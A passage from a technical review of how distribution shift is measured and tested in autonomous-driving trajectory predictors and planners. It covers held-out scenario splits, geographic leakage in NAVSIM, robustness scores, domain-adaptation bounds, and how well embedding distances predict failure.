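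The most serious flaw of t-SNE for work on distribution shift is that it cannot draw one point as extremely far from all the others, whatever the data, as the 2025 paper proves. A query unlike anything in the training set will therefore appear near some cloud of familiar scenes. Westny and colleagues print a t-SNE plot of their datasets but compute their divergences from the full 32-dimensional embeddings. A histogram of those full-dimensional distances, with familiar and shifted scenes in different colours, is as easy to read as a t-SNE plot and shows the outliers.

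## Building test sets with a known shift

A large distance between two sets of embeddings shows that the scenes differ, but not whether a driving model will do worse on the second set. To find out, a developer needs a test set that differs from the training data in a known way. Recordings from a new city contain unfamiliar scenes, but they may also come from different cameras and have different labels. A developer can instead divide an existing dataset so that the training part lacks something the test part contains, which costs less and often isolates the intended difference better.

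### Describing scenarios and withholding some of them

Navarro and colleagues define such a split with two functions. A characterization function c turns each scenario s into a description c(s), which can be a number, a category or an embedding. A splitting function f then uses c(s) to place the scenario in the seen or unseen part. Models train and validate only on seen scenarios, and the unseen ones form the test set. For instance, c could count the pedestrians in a scenario, and f could withhold every scenario with more than ten. All the scenarios come from one dataset, so the sensors, labels and format stay the same.

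Ye, Zhou and Wang (2023), in *Improving the Generalizability of Trajectory Prediction Models with Frenét-Based Domain Normalization*, used Argoverse, a dataset of recorded traffic, to build a test set with a known shift. They described each record by 21 features, such as how sharply the lanes bend and where their boundaries lie. They reduced these features to two numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, and then sorted the records into ten groups with k-means clustering. Seven groups supplied 143,202 training records and 35,800 validation records, and the other three supplied 66,412 test records.

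Four of the five predictors had a final error (minFDE) 5% to 15% higher on the unseen groups than on the validation records. The error of the fifth, a nearest-neighbour method, rose from 1.39 m to 3.75 m. This method builds its forecasts from similar training examples, so it forecasts poorly when there are none. Road shape seems to cause the gap. When the researchers gave one predictor, HiVT, positions measured along and across the lane's centre line, which removes most of the road's curvature from the input, its gap shrank from 14.5% to 1.9%.

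Ye and colleagues also plotted the ten groups and noted that none overlap. That is weak evidence of a real shift, because k-means assigns every point to the nearest group centre, so the groups cannot overlap in those two dimensions even if the records form one continuous cloud. A test record just across a boundary may be nearly identical to records in the training set.

### Selecting scenes by safety

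Road shape is a weak indicator of danger, so *SafeShift* (Stoler, Navarro and colleagues, 2023) scores scenarios by how close they came to a conflict. The score combines measures of each road user's motion, such as speed and acceleration, with measures for each pair, such as the time until they would collide. A recording can look calm only because someone braked early. To catch such cases, *SafeShift* also scores a hypothetical future in which a road user continues along its lane at constant speed while the others move as recorded, and keeps the higher of the two scores.

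They withheld the highest-scoring 20% of about 170,000 scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. They also repeated the 2023 clustering method on the same data. The table gives results for two predictors, MTR (Motion Transformer) and the older A-VRNN. Each arrow goes from the validation figure to the test figure. Collision figures are averages per predicted path.

| Split | Collisions, recorded paths | Collisions, MTR | Collisions, A-VRNN | Final error, MTR (m) |
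|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.008 → 0.009 | 0.062 → 0.061 | 0.057 → 0.058 | 1.58 → 1.59 |
| Road clusters | 0.009 → 0.007 | 0.060 → 0.051 | 0.062 → 0.049 | 1.50 → 1.55 |
| Safety score | 0.005 → 0.017 | 0.044 → 0.100 | 0.042 → 0.099 | 1.59 → 1.59 |

Under the safety split, MTR's collisions more than doubled while its final error did not change, because other road users were closer. Collisions for the recorded paths also more than tripled, so the withheld scenes leave less room for any path. A model trained on thousands of similar scenes might also have collided more often in them. The doubling therefore shows that the scenes are riskier, but not how much of the extra risk comes from the model's unfamiliarity with them.

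The safety score also depends on what happened after the moment of prediction. Suppose a cyclist approaches a junction in two scenarios with nearly identical histories, then stops in one and rides out in the other. The second scenario gets the higher score and is more likely to be in the test set. Training data selected this way contain too many calm endings, so the split changes p(y|x) as well as p(x). No distance computed from the histories can reveal that part of the shift. LongComp avoids the problem by describing scenarios from the observed history alone.

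### Three shifts from one dataset

*ControlledShifts* (Navarro et al.) applies the method along three axes to the same set of about 45,000 Waymo scenarios. Each split uses 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing.

| Axis | Description of a scenario | Withheld for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Background agents | Number of road users that human annotators considered irrelevant to the recording vehicle's behaviour | The scenarios with the most, after deleting those road users |
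| Safety relevance | Safety score, recalculated from the recording vehicle's perspective | The scenarios with the highest scores |
| Road layout | Embedding of the map | The most clearly separated clusters of maps |

Deleting irrelevant road users should not change the forecast for the recording vehicle, so the first axis tests whether a predictor depends on them.

The road-layout axis needs a way to compare whole maps. Navarro and colleagues turn each map into a graph, a set of points joined by links, and embed it with NetLSD, a descriptor based on how heat would spread through the graph. Let λ<sub>j</sub> be the eigenvalues of the graph's normalized Laplacian, a matrix that encodes which points are linked. The heat trace is

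h(t) = Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(−λ<sub>j</sub> t)

If each point starts with one unit of heat, h(t) is the total amount still at the point where it started after time t. At small t, heat has reached only the nearest points, so h depends on local connections, while at large t it depends on the overall structure. The embedding lists h(t) for many values of t. Three points connected in a row have eigenvalues 0, 1 and 2, so h(1) ≈ 1.50. Three points connected in a triangle have 0, 1.5 and 1.5, so h(1) ≈ 1.45.

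The descriptor h does not depend on the order in which a file lists the lanes. It is also the same for a junction and its mirror image, so h alone cannot distinguish left-hand from right-hand traffic.

Navarro and colleagues chose which maps to withhold by sorting the embeddings into ten clusters and computing silhouette scores. A map's score is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the other maps in its cluster and b is its average distance to the maps in the nearest other cluster. A map with a = 1 and b = 4 scores 0.75. Clusters that merely divide a continuous cloud of embeddings score low, so selecting by silhouette score is less likely than plain k-means to leave near-copies of the test maps in training.

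This rule withheld the straight corridors described earlier, so the results show how a model trained on complicated roads performs on simple ones. They provide little evidence about how a model trained on corridors would perform at its first large junction.

The three test sets also have little overlap. Most pairs overlap by 8% to 9%, measured as shared scenarios divided by all scenarios in either set. Two independent random draws of 15% would overlap by 0.15²/(0.30 − 0.15²) ≈ 8%, so a scenario withheld on one axis is generally no more likely than any other to be withheld on another. The background and safety sets overlap by only 1%.

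### Separating difficulty from unfamiliarity

Navarro and colleagues trained four predictors that use the map and surrounding traffic: AutoBot, SceneTransformer, Wayformer and a reduced version of MTR. They also trained a small baseline that receives only the recording vehicle's past motion. The table shows the percentage change in minFDE from validation to test.

| Predictor | Random split | Background agents | Safety relevance | Road layout |
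|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own motion only | +1.2 | +12.3 | +3.0 | −4.6 |
| AutoBot | −0.7 | +27.4 | +21.2 | +36.6 |
| SceneTransformer | +1.3 | +23.2 | +8.1 | +17.5 |
| Wayformer | +0.9 | +21.3 | +11.5 | +8.0 |
| MTR | +0.2 | +21.3 | +10.6 | +7.6 |
| Mean of all five | +0.6 | +21.1 | +10.9 | +13.0 |

The background-agent shift appears to do the most damage on average, but deleting other road users cannot explain the baseline's 12.3% rise, because the baseline never receives them. That rise must come from the scenes themselves, in which the vehicle's motion is evidently harder to predict. The road layouts are the opposite case, as noted earlier, because the baseline does better on them while the other predictors do worse.

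A rough correction is to divide each predictor's change by the baseline's. With e for a predictor's error and b for the baseline's,

adjusted change = (e<sub>unseen</sub>/e<sub>seen</sub>) / (b<sub>unseen</sub>/b<sub>seen</sub>) − 1

The adjusted change for AutoBot on road layouts is 1.366/0.954 − 1, or 43%. The average over the four predictors is about 10% for background agents, 10% for safety relevance and 23% for road layout. After the correction, road layout is clearly the most damaging of the three shifts.

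The correction assumes that a harder scene raises every model's error by the same proportion, which may be wrong. The baseline's error is already 8 m on familiar layouts, against 2.5 m for AutoBot. The baseline was also trained only on seen scenarios, so the shift may raise its error too, for instance when the corridors involve unfamiliar speeds. The correction is best used to find the direction of the bias, not its exact size.

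Collision rates changed differently from displacement errors. On average, they fell by 21.9% on the background axis and 5.4% on the road-layout axis, and rose by 25.6% on the safety axis. Deleting road users leaves fewer to collide with, and long corridors have few crossings. Someone who looked only at collision rates might therefore conclude that unfamiliar road layouts make forecasts safer.

As on *Fail2Drive*, relative changes can mislead. On the safety axis, AutoBot's collision rate rose by 44.7%, from 2.2% to 3.2%, while Wayformer's rose by only 26.9%, from 5.2% to 6.6%. Yet AutoBot still collided less often on unfamiliar scenes than Wayformer did on familiar ones.

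Navarro and colleagues trained each model once per split, so some of the differences they attribute to the shifts may come from the random seed. The large, consistent patterns in the table are probably real, but MTR got 7.6% worse and Wayformer 8.0%, which is too small a difference to rank one above the other.

### The two robustness scores

To summarize results over several metrics and axes, Navarro and colleagues calculate two robustness scores. Each starts from a ratio of errors, with a reference error r on top, so that higher is better:

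score = average over metrics of √[(r<sub>seen</sub>/e<sub>seen</sub>) · (r<sub>unseen</sub>/e<sub>unseen</sub>)]

For the quality score, r is the error of the own-motion baseline on the same scenarios. For the stability score, r is the error of the same type of predictor trained and tested on the random split. The table averages the published scores over the three axes.

| Predictor | Quality | Stability |
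|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Own motion only | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The own-motion baseline is by far the least accurate predictor but has the best stability score, so neither accuracy nor stability is much use alone. The stability score can also hide a drop in performance. On the safety axis, Wayformer's minFDE rose by 11.5% from seen to unseen scenarios, yet its stability score was 1.033, which suggests that it did slightly better than without a shift. Withholding the most dangerous scenarios made the validation set easier, and Wayformer's error there was 2.113 m, compared with 2.306 m under the random split. The ratios of random-split minFDE to safety-split minFDE are 2.306/2.113 = 1.09 for seen scenarios and 2.327/2.356 = 0.99 for unseen ones, with a geometric mean of 1.04. The lower error on seen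 scenarios offset the higher error on unseen ones. Readers need the separate seen and unseen errors to tell how much performance dropped.

### Places that occur in both training and test data

A test can also be more familiar to the model than it looks if its scenes come from streets where the training vehicles had already driven. Much of the evidence on this comes from the NAVSIM benchmark, which *NAVSIM* (2024) presents as a middle ground between open-loop and closed-loop testing. A model receives a real scene and plans the next four seconds. A simple simulator then carries out the plan while the other road users repeat their recorded movements.

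The result is the Predictive Driver Model Score, or PDMS:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C)/12

NC measures whether the vehicle avoids collisions that are its fault, and DAC is 1 if the vehicle stays on the drivable area and 0 otherwise. TTC measures whether the vehicle keeps a safe time to collision, EP measures its progress, and C measures its comfort. Benchmarks multiply the average by 100, so a plan with full marks except for 0.9 in progress scores 11.5/12, or about 96. If the same plan puts one corner of the car a few centimetres outside the drivable area, it scores 0 because DAC is 0.

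Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, found that 89.6% of NAVSIM's test scenes lie within 4 m of a training scene. They divided the dataset's four cities into regions and assigned each region entirely to training, validation or testing, which reduced the share to 0.2%. The new training set still covers all four cities and is almost the same size, with 83,945 scenes instead of 85,109.

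Poh and colleagues then trained each model once on the original training set and once on the geographic one. They tested both versions on the same 7,941 scenes, which were in neither training set. The original version might have trained on other drives through the same places, but the geographic version had not. Using the same scenes controls for difficulty much better than a baseline does. Testing each version on its own test set would have mixed the effect of the training data with the difficulty of the scenes.

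| Model | PDMS, original training | PDMS, geographic training | Gap | Gap where a training drive had passed | Gap elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.45 | 81.39 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| Latent TransFuser | 81.02 | 77.19 | 3.8 | 5.0 | −2.8 |
| DrivoR | 93.16 | 89.72 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Ego-MLP | 64.34 | 62.82 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

DiffusionDrive uses cameras and LiDAR, while Latent TransFuser and DrivoR use only cameras. Ego-MLP receives only the vehicle's own state and past path, so it cannot recognize a place. Its gap of 1.5 points roughly indicates how much the change in training data matters apart from place recognition.

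The strongest evidence is in the last two columns, which separate the 6,769 scenes where an original training drive had passed within 5 m in nearly the same direction from the 1,172 where none had. The three sensor-based models benefited from the original training data in the first group and hardly or not at all in the second. Latent TransFuser's −2.8 comes from about ten drives by one vehicle in Singapore, and the gap is close to zero without them. Poh and colleagues trained DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser three times on each split, and the overall gap was positive in all 18 pairings of an original and a geographic version.

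If they had tested each version only on its own test set, the gaps would have been 2.1, 0.3 and 1.4 points, and Ego-MLP would have improved by 2.3. A developer who replaces a leaky test set with a clean one and gets almost the same score should therefore not conclude that the leak was harmless, because the new scenes may be easier.

DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser predict a map of their surroundings from a single moment of sensor data, and these predictions show that the models had memorized road layouts from the training data. With the original training, DiffusionDrive predicted roads outside the cameras' view almost as accurately as visible ones (IoU of 0.65 versus 0.66). With the geographic training, its IoU was 0.48 for roads outside the view and 0.54 for visible ones. In one scene, the original versions also left out a piece of drivable road that is missing from the map labels,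 while the geographic versions predicted it. Training without the map task did not close the gap in driving scores.

Remembering streets is thus another shortcut, and it raises a model's score when the test uses the same streets. The drop in score at new places comes mostly from complete failures. DiffusionDrive scored 0 in 5.4% of scenes with the original training and 10.6% with the geographic training, and its average score in the remaining scenes fell by only 1.4 points.

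The overlap also occurs in datasets other than NAVSIM. Poh and colleagues cite earlier measurements of about 85% for the standard split of nuScenes, another widely used driving dataset, and 54% for Argoverse 2. On a geographic split of nuScenes, SparseDrive's collision rate rose from 0.08% to 0.79%, and its average position error rose from 0.61 m to 0.76 m. The two splits have different test sets, so harder scenes may account for some of the increase.

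### Withholding a whole city

A city hold-out removes every scene of one city from training and tests on that city. It is simpler than dividing each city into regions, but it also removes the local road design, signs and driving habits from the training data.

Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, withheld Pittsburgh from DrivoR's training and found no loss in performance. DrivoR scored 39.0 on Pittsburgh scenes when its training included the city and 42.7 when it did not. These are EPDMS scores, which extend PDMS with terms for traffic lights, lane keeping and the like. They also withheld two towns in CARLA, where DrivoR's success rate went from 24.1% to 27.7%. They concluded that DrivoR's performance was unlikely to come mainly from memorized locations.

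Poh and colleagues followed the same protocol with other models. When Pittsburgh was withheld from training, DiffusionDrive lost 10.8 PDMS points on the Pittsburgh scenes of NAVSIM's ordinary test set, and Latent TransFuser lost 10.6. Ego-MLP lost 3.3 points, so about 7 points of the other models' losses probably depend on sensor input. All three models lost less than one point in the other three cities, so the Pittsburgh losses are unlikely to be a general effect of having less training data.

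The two studies used different scenes as well as different models. Löwens and colleagues tested on NAVSIM's harder second version, which combines recorded scenes with artificial views from positions off the recorded path. Poh and colleagues tested only on recorded scenes. On the recorded part of the harder version, they found that withholding Pittsburgh lowered DiffusionDrive's score by 19.4 EPDMS points and Latent TransFuser's by 15.9. Perhaps having memorized a street helps a model less when the viewpoint is artificial, or perhaps DrivoR relies less on memorization than the other two models. Testing DrivoR on both kinds of scene and reporting the results separately would help decide between these explanations.

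The conclusions also conflict less than they seem to. DrivoR's 3.4-point gap in the regional split is small compared with its total score of 93, so memorized places can inflate that score without being the main reason for it.

The main experiment by Löwens and colleagues shows another limit of geographic splits. They replaced DrivoR's camera input with stored encodings of earlier drives within 20 m of the same place, which gave the model the road layout but no information about current traffic. It still reached a PDMS of 91.1, compared with 93.7 with cameras and 72.9 with only the vehicle's speed, acceleration and navigation command. At a new place, a model with cameras can get the same layout from the images. A high score on a version of NAVSIM whose training and test locations don't overlap would therefore show that the model can follow unfamiliar roads, but would be weak evidence that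 the model reacts to other road users.

### Withholding highways

A developer can also withhold a type of road. In *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving*, Ceresini, Pirazzoli and colleagues (2026) trained a planner on simulated city streets and roundabouts in Parma. They tested it in closed loop on 40 familiar scenarios and 10 withheld ones, which were highway sections and city streets from other parts of the map. Training speeds averaged about 23 km/h, while highway traffic reached 90 km/h.

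The planner did slightly better on the withheld scenarios than on the familiar ones. It stayed on the road in 98% of withheld episodes, compared with 93.75% of familiar ones, and its collision rate was 2.75%, compared with 3.75%. The 2.75% figure is puzzling because the test had 100 withheld episodes, so each collision should add a full percentage point.

Ceresini and colleagues attribute the better scores partly to highways having fewer tight turns and complicated interactions, so the scores cannot show that the planner was unaffected by the shift. In the videos, it had more trouble staying in the middle of the lane at highway speed, which none of the reported metrics measure. The published figures also combine highways with the withheld city streets. Testing a second planner, whose training data included highways, on the same highway sections would show how much the missing data hurt performance.

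### Checking a published "unseen" test

Papers use "unseen" for anything from a new frame of a familiar street to a new kind of road. These checks help to establish what a particular test withheld and what a drop in its score means:

- **Find the unit of the split.** If scenarios are short clips from longer recordings, a random split can put neighbouring clips on opposite sides. Whole drives should stay together, and a claim about new places requires whole regions.
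- **Measure the overlap in metres.** For each test scene, find the nearest training scene with a similar heading. Poh and colleagues found no clear advantage beyond 5 m, but a model with a longer view of the road may need a larger margin. Some benchmarks do not publish positions, in which case the claim is hard to verify.
- **Include the validation set.** In NAVSIM, 80.4% of test scenes lie within 4 m of a validation scene. A developer who uses validation scores to choose between model versions may favour one that happens to suit the test streets.
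- **Trace the starting weights.** A model may have trained on the withheld scenes before the new split existed. Retraining only its last layers on the clean training set does not remove them from its history.
- **Ask what else changed.** The new training set should be about the same size as the old one, with a similar mix of cities and manoeuvres. Otherwise the model may do worse because it has less data, or less data of one kind.
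- **Look for a control for difficulty.** The best is a second model that trained on similar scenes and takes the same test. Failing that, a baseline that cannot register the shift shows whether the test scenes are harder or easier in general. Paired simulator routes serve the same purpose.
- **Check the distance independently.** The withheld scenes should lie further from the training data than ordinary validation scenes do, in an embedding that played no part in choosing them. If the same embedding selected the scenes, a large distance is guaranteed and proves nothing.
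- **Read the absolute scores and the spread.** A percentage drop needs the scores on both sides, at least one safety metric and results from several training runs. Error bars should come from resampling whole drives, not single scenes.

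## How well distance predicts failure

If a model's errors increase as scenes get farther from its training data, a developer can use distance to estimate how well the model will perform on new scenes before anyone labels them. Learning theory gives some support for this, but only under a condition that developers cannot check by measuring distance.

### A bound on the error after a shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on a model's error on a new distribution. Their theorem covers binary decisions, such as whether or not to brake. Let S be the training distribution, T the new distribution and H the set of models that training could produce. For a model h in H with error rates ε<sub>S</sub>(h) and ε<sub>T</sub>(h),

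ε<sub>T</sub>(h) ≤ ε<sub>S</sub>(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The first term is the error on familiar scenes, which an ordinary test measures. The second is a divergence based on how often pairs of models disagree:

d(S, T) = 2 · sup over h, h′ in H of |P<sub>S</sub>(h ≠ h′) − P<sub>T</sub>(h ≠ h′)|

If two models in H make the same decision in every training scene but disagree in 30% of the new ones, d is at least 0.6 and the second term is at least 0.3. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of the two error rates that any single model in H can reach, so it is small when one model could do well on both distributions.

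To prove the bound, let h\* be the best joint model, the one that reaches λ. When h is wrong on a new scene, either h\* is wrong too or the two disagree, so ε<sub>T</sub>(h) is at most ε<sub>T</sub>(h\*) plus their rate of disagreement on T. By the definition of d, that rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on S by at most ½d. They can disagree on S only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most ε<sub>S</sub>(h) + ε<sub>S</sub>(h\*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

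A large λ makes distance uninformative. Suppose that images of empty two-lane roads in Boston and Singapore were identical, and that the model received nothing else. The divergence would be 0, but the correct lane would be the right-hand one in Boston and the left-hand one in Singapore. Any model's error rates in the two cities would therefore add up to 1, so λ = 1, and a model that was perfect in Boston would fail every time in Singapore. If the model also received the direction of each lane, it could be right in both cities and λ would be close to 0. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds the same kinds of term in other bounds, and also warns that zero divergence may not be enough. Unlabelled scenes are not enough to determine λ, because it depends on the correct answers.

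Shortcuts instead affect the bound through its second term. The cone rule and the free-road rule agree in all the training scenes but disagree whenever a lane is blocked and there are no cones. If every new scene is like this, d = 2 and the bound allows an error rate of 1, which is the cone rule's error rate in those scenes. λ is 0 because the free-road rule is right everywhere. The missing cones therefore increase the theorem's divergence, but they may not increase an embedding distance, because it compares the scenes themselves and not the decisions of models that fit the training data equally well.

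Ben-David and colleagues point out that nobody can estimate KL divergence accurately from finite samples without assumptions about the distributions. Their own divergence avoids this problem. A simpler version, which uses single models instead of pairs, can be estimated by training a classifier to tell the two sets of scenes apart. If the sets are the same size and the classifier's accuracy is a, the estimate is 2(2a − 1). An accuracy of 53.4%, which a classifier reached when comparing different weeks of driving in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, gives 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 2. A better classifier might give a larger estimate.

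The bound is too loose to give a useful number for a modern driving model. When the divergence comes from m unlabelled scenes on each side, the theorem adds

4 √[(2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m]

where v measures how flexible the models in H are (their VC dimension) and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. With v = 1,000, a million scenes on each side and δ = 0.05, this adds 0.68. A large neural network is far more flexible, so the total exceeds 1, which is true of any error rate. The theorem also treats T as fixed, whereas in closed loop the model's own actions change which scenes it meets.

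Even a tight bound would only limit how large the error can be, so a large distance allows failure but does not cause it. In Roosild's experiment, removing every second frame raised the distance about fourfold but the steering error by only 8%. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how closely distance and error are related.

### Predicting transfer between 24 datasets

Westny and colleagues tested the relation between distance and failure on whole datasets. Their encoder, described earlier, turns each scene into 32 numbers, and they summarize each dataset with one Gaussian. Of the 24 datasets, seven come from vehicles, ten from drones and seven from fixed cameras. The traffic ranges from vehicles on German motorways and roundabouts to pedestrians outside a university.

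They then trained a trajectory predictor, QCNet, separately on each dataset and tested it on the other 23 without further training. This gave 24 × 23 = 552 pairs of training and test datasets. They picked QCNet partly because its architecture differs from the encoder's, and they shrank it from 7.66 million parameters to 1.35 million to make so many runs practical. They scored the predictions by minADE for six paths over three seconds.

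Distance and error were compared using Spearman's rank correlation, ρ. It is 1 if ranking the pairs by distance gives the same order as ranking them by error, −1 if it gives the reverse order, and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Measure of difference | Spearman's ρ with error |
|---|---|
| KL(test‖training) | 0.811 |
| Ratio of mean speeds | 0.624 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.482 |
| L1 distance (sum of absolute differences) | 0.468 |
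| MMD | 0.412 |

Mean speed is a useful baseline because it needs no encoder. A predictor trained on pedestrians will predict poorly on a motorway, and errors in metres can also be larger in fast traffic. Three of the four embedding distances did worse than mean speed, so a learned embedding does not guarantee a better prediction. In a regression that removed weak predictors step by step, KL divergence stayed in longest. Mean speed stayed in longer than the datasets' size, number of road users, mix of road users and length of history, so it probably carries some information that the divergence lacks.

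KL divergence may predict failure better than the other three distances partly because it is asymmetric. The other distances are the same in both directions, although transfer between two datasets depends on which one the model was trained on. The divergence is 358 with Waymo as the training set and nuScenes as the test set, and 36,602 with the two swapped. In two earlier studies that Westny and colleagues cite, predictors trained on Waymo, Argoverse or Argoverse 2 did much better on nuScenes than predictors trained on nuScenes did on those datasets. A t-SNE plot, which is weaker evidence, shows nuScenes covering a small part of the region that the larger vehicle datasets cover.

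The size of this asymmetry depends on the encoder. Westny and colleagues trained a second encoder without Waymo and two other datasets, to simulate new data arriving. This encoder gave divergences of 134 and 968 in the two directions, so their ratio fell from about 100 to 7. The order stayed the same, and Waymo was still close to Argoverse. A developer can therefore use these values to rank training sets, but a divergence twice as large does not mean twice the error.

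Ranking training sets is also the most practical use of distance. For each test dataset, Westny and colleagues chose one training dataset by a simple rule and compared that choice with the best of the 23 candidates.

| Rule for choosing the training data | Average rank of the choice | Among the best three (%) | Extra error over the best choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest KL divergence | 3.0 | 83.3 | 21.0 |
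| Closest mean speed | 6.3 | 37.5 | 69.5 |
| Largest dataset | 9.1 | 20.8 | 243.2 |
| Random | 11.9 | 13.2 | 667.4 |

The divergence was also related to the results of fine-tuning, meaning further training on a second dataset. Predictors fine-tuned on Argoverse generally ended up better if their first dataset had been close to it. Fine-tuning can also make a model less accurate on its first dataset. Across 20 pairs drawn from five datasets, this loss of accuracy had a correlation of 0.729 with the divergence, though with so few pairs the 95% interval is wide, from 0.403 to 0.913. The correlation also depended on the number of coordinates in the embedding, from 0.504 with 16 coordinates to 0.874 with 128. For transfer without fine-tuning, however, 128 coordinates gave the worst result of the four sizes tested.

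### How far to trust the correlation

The published 95% interval for the main result, 0.782 to 0.840, is about as narrow as 552 independent pairs would give. But the pairs are not independent. Each dataset appears in 46 of them, 23 times as training data and 23 times as test data, so one unusual dataset can shift dozens of data points together. Resampling whole datasets instead of pairs would account for this overlap and probably give a wider interval.

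The pedestrian datasets matter more, because a distance that only separated walking from driving would rank many pairs correctly. Five of the 24 datasets contain only pedestrians, and 210 of the 552 pairs (38%) involve at least one of them. With the second encoder, the divergence between two pedestrian datasets was always below 30, but it was around 300,000 when the training data was a pedestrian dataset and the test data was the motorway dataset highD.

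Such a split can produce a high correlation by itself. Suppose half the pairs have short distances and low errors, the other half have long distances and high errors, and distance is unrelated to error within each half. With many pairs, ρ is still 0.75. A correlation computed only on vehicle datasets would show how much of the 0.811 comes from the split, but Westny and colleagues do not report one, even in their supplement.

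The problem affects their results on choosing training data less, because each choice compares candidates for the same test set. Choosing the candidate with the lowest divergence gave one of the best three for 20 of the 24 test sets. Even if all five pedestrian sets were among those 20, the method succeeded for 15 of the other 19. Part of that success may still come from matching motorway training data with motorway test sets.

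Measuring error in metres is another weakness, because it mixes the effect of the shift with the difficulty of the test data. Pedestrians move slowly, so almost any predictor has a small error on them, as Westny and colleagues acknowledge. Dividing each error by the error of a predictor trained on the test dataset's own training scenes would isolate the generalization gap.

Westny and colleagues also chose the settings for the covariance matrices by comparing how well they predicted the same transfer results. The best setting reached a correlation of 0.817, but they chose a more stable one with a median divergence 875 times smaller. Embeddings with 16, 64 and 128 coordinates, each with its own selected settings, reached 0.781, 0.746 and 0.736, so the result does not depend on one lucky choice. However, a fair estimate for new datasets would come from choosing the settings on some datasets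 and computing the correlation on others.

An older driving study shows that distance and error can be related without a real shift. In *Case study on the use of the SafeML approach*, Bergler, Tavakoli Kolagari and Lundqvist cropped single objects from the street images in nuImages and trained a network to sort them into 23 classes. SafeML compares two datasets through their cumulative distributions, which give the share of values below each possible value. One of its five measures, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, is the largest vertical gap between the two curves.

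Bergler and colleagues computed these distances between the training and test images of each class and concluded that the distances correlate with accuracy, but they give no correlation coefficient. Barriers stood out, with unusually large distances and an accuracy of 76%, against 86% to 98% for the other classes. The images of barriers varied a lot, which would explain both the large distances and the low accuracy.

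The test images came from a random split of labelled images, not from new conditions. In such a split, a small or varied class tends to have lower accuracy, and chance differences between the samples tend to give it a larger distance. The study also tested an object classifier, not a driving model. It is an early example of the idea, but hardly evidence that a vehicle could detect when road conditions differ from its training data.

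### From datasets to single scenes

A developer can use a ranking of datasets to choose Waymo as the training data for a predictor that will be tested on nuScenes, but not to identify which nuScenes scenes the predictor will get wrong. Identifying those scenes requires a distance for each one, and few studies relate such distances to planning errors. Keser and colleagues found a modest relation for pixel labelling, which is only one part of driving.

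Poh and colleagues measured physical distance, in metres, from each test scene to the nearest training drive. When they compared the original and geographic NAVSIM splits, the benefit of training on the original split was largest where a training drive had passed within 2 m of the test scene. Beyond 5 m, the benefit was indistinguishable from zero. The model without sensors showed no such trend.

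For DiffusionDrive, the benefit was larger at visited places than at unvisited ones by 13.4 points in Pittsburgh, 6.1 in Singapore and 5.3 in Boston, so the mix of cities cannot explain the difference. Las Vegas had too few unvisited places to judge. The original version led by about 7 points on scenes that only it had trained on, almost the same as its lead on new scenes at visited places, so having driven through a place before helped nearly as much as having trained on the exact scene.

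This is unusually clean evidence because it compares both versions of a model on the same test. It also shows that the effect of distance need not be gradual. The benefit disappears within a few metres, and models do no worse on a test scene 500 m from any training drive than on one 10 m away. A correlation over all distances could be weak even though the first 5 m matter a great deal, so it helps to plot error against distance before summarising the relation in one number.

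However, position doesn't describe the traffic, so a monitor also needs an embedding. *ATLAS* (Fang, Yao and Cheng, 2026), a robotics study, suggests that the choice of layer can decide whether the distance works. The study examined LeWM, a model that predicts how a compressed representation of the scene will change under different actions, then chooses the actions whose predicted result is closest to the goal. In one task, LeWM had to push a T-shaped block into place.

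Fang and colleagues measured how well distance from the training data predicted failure at this task, using AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen failed attempt has a larger distance than a randomly chosen successful one. The AUROC was 0.76 with features from the image encoder, but 0.44, slightly worse than chance, with the compressed representation that the planner uses. The encoder's features contained information about which scenes were unfamiliar, but much of it was missing from the planner's representation.

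They also split the attempts at each task into a more familiar and a less familiar half. Their method's largest gain came in a two-room navigation task, where LeWM reached its goal in 74.8% of the familiar attempts and 41.2% of the unfamiliar ones. Unusual routes may also be harder, which could explain some of that difference.

As a remedy, they trained the planner's representation to preserve the relative distances between the encoder's features and added a new method of keeping the representation well spread. Success in the two-room task rose to 87.0% and 61.0%, and the other two tasks improved slightly. These are simulated robots with simple goals, so the figures do not apply to cars. Developers who measure distance in a car's driving model should still compare several hidden layers, because the one closest to the decision may be the least informative.

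### Failures close to the training data

A distance computed from almost any layer would miss some driving failures. At the roadworks in *Fail2Drive*, removing only the cones or only the warning sign reduced a model's score to 0, yet such a small edit may hardly change an embedding of the whole scene.

A model can also ignore an input. *MTR-VP* (2025) reports on planners that receive camera images and the vehicle's past path but fail to combine the two properly. In effect, they extended the past path and made little use of the images. The paper predicts, from this finding rather than from a test, that they will go wrong at bends, roadworks and closed lanes.

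For such a planner, a distance based on past motion would be small in front of a closed lane, because the motion leading up to it is ordinary. A distance based on images might be large, but it would be just as large for an unfamiliar building beside an open road, which wouldn't make the planner fail. The planner fails because it doesn't respond to the one part of the image that matters, and neither distance measures this.

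Overall scores can hide these cases. Suppose 80% of a model's failures happen in scenes further from the training data than any success, and the other 20% happen in scenes whose distances are distributed like those of the successes. The AUROC is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, which most readers would call very good, even though the distance gives no warning of one failure in five.

### Validating a distance on your own model

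A developer can check a distance with a modest number of test scenes. The first step is to group the scenes by scenario type, before looking at any errors, and to include some edited scenes in which a likely cue is missing. The next is to compute each group's median distance from the training data and the model's failure rate, preferably in closed loop. With n groups, and D for the difference between a group's rank by distance and its rank by failure rate,

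ρ = 1 − 6 Σ D² / [n(n² − 1)]

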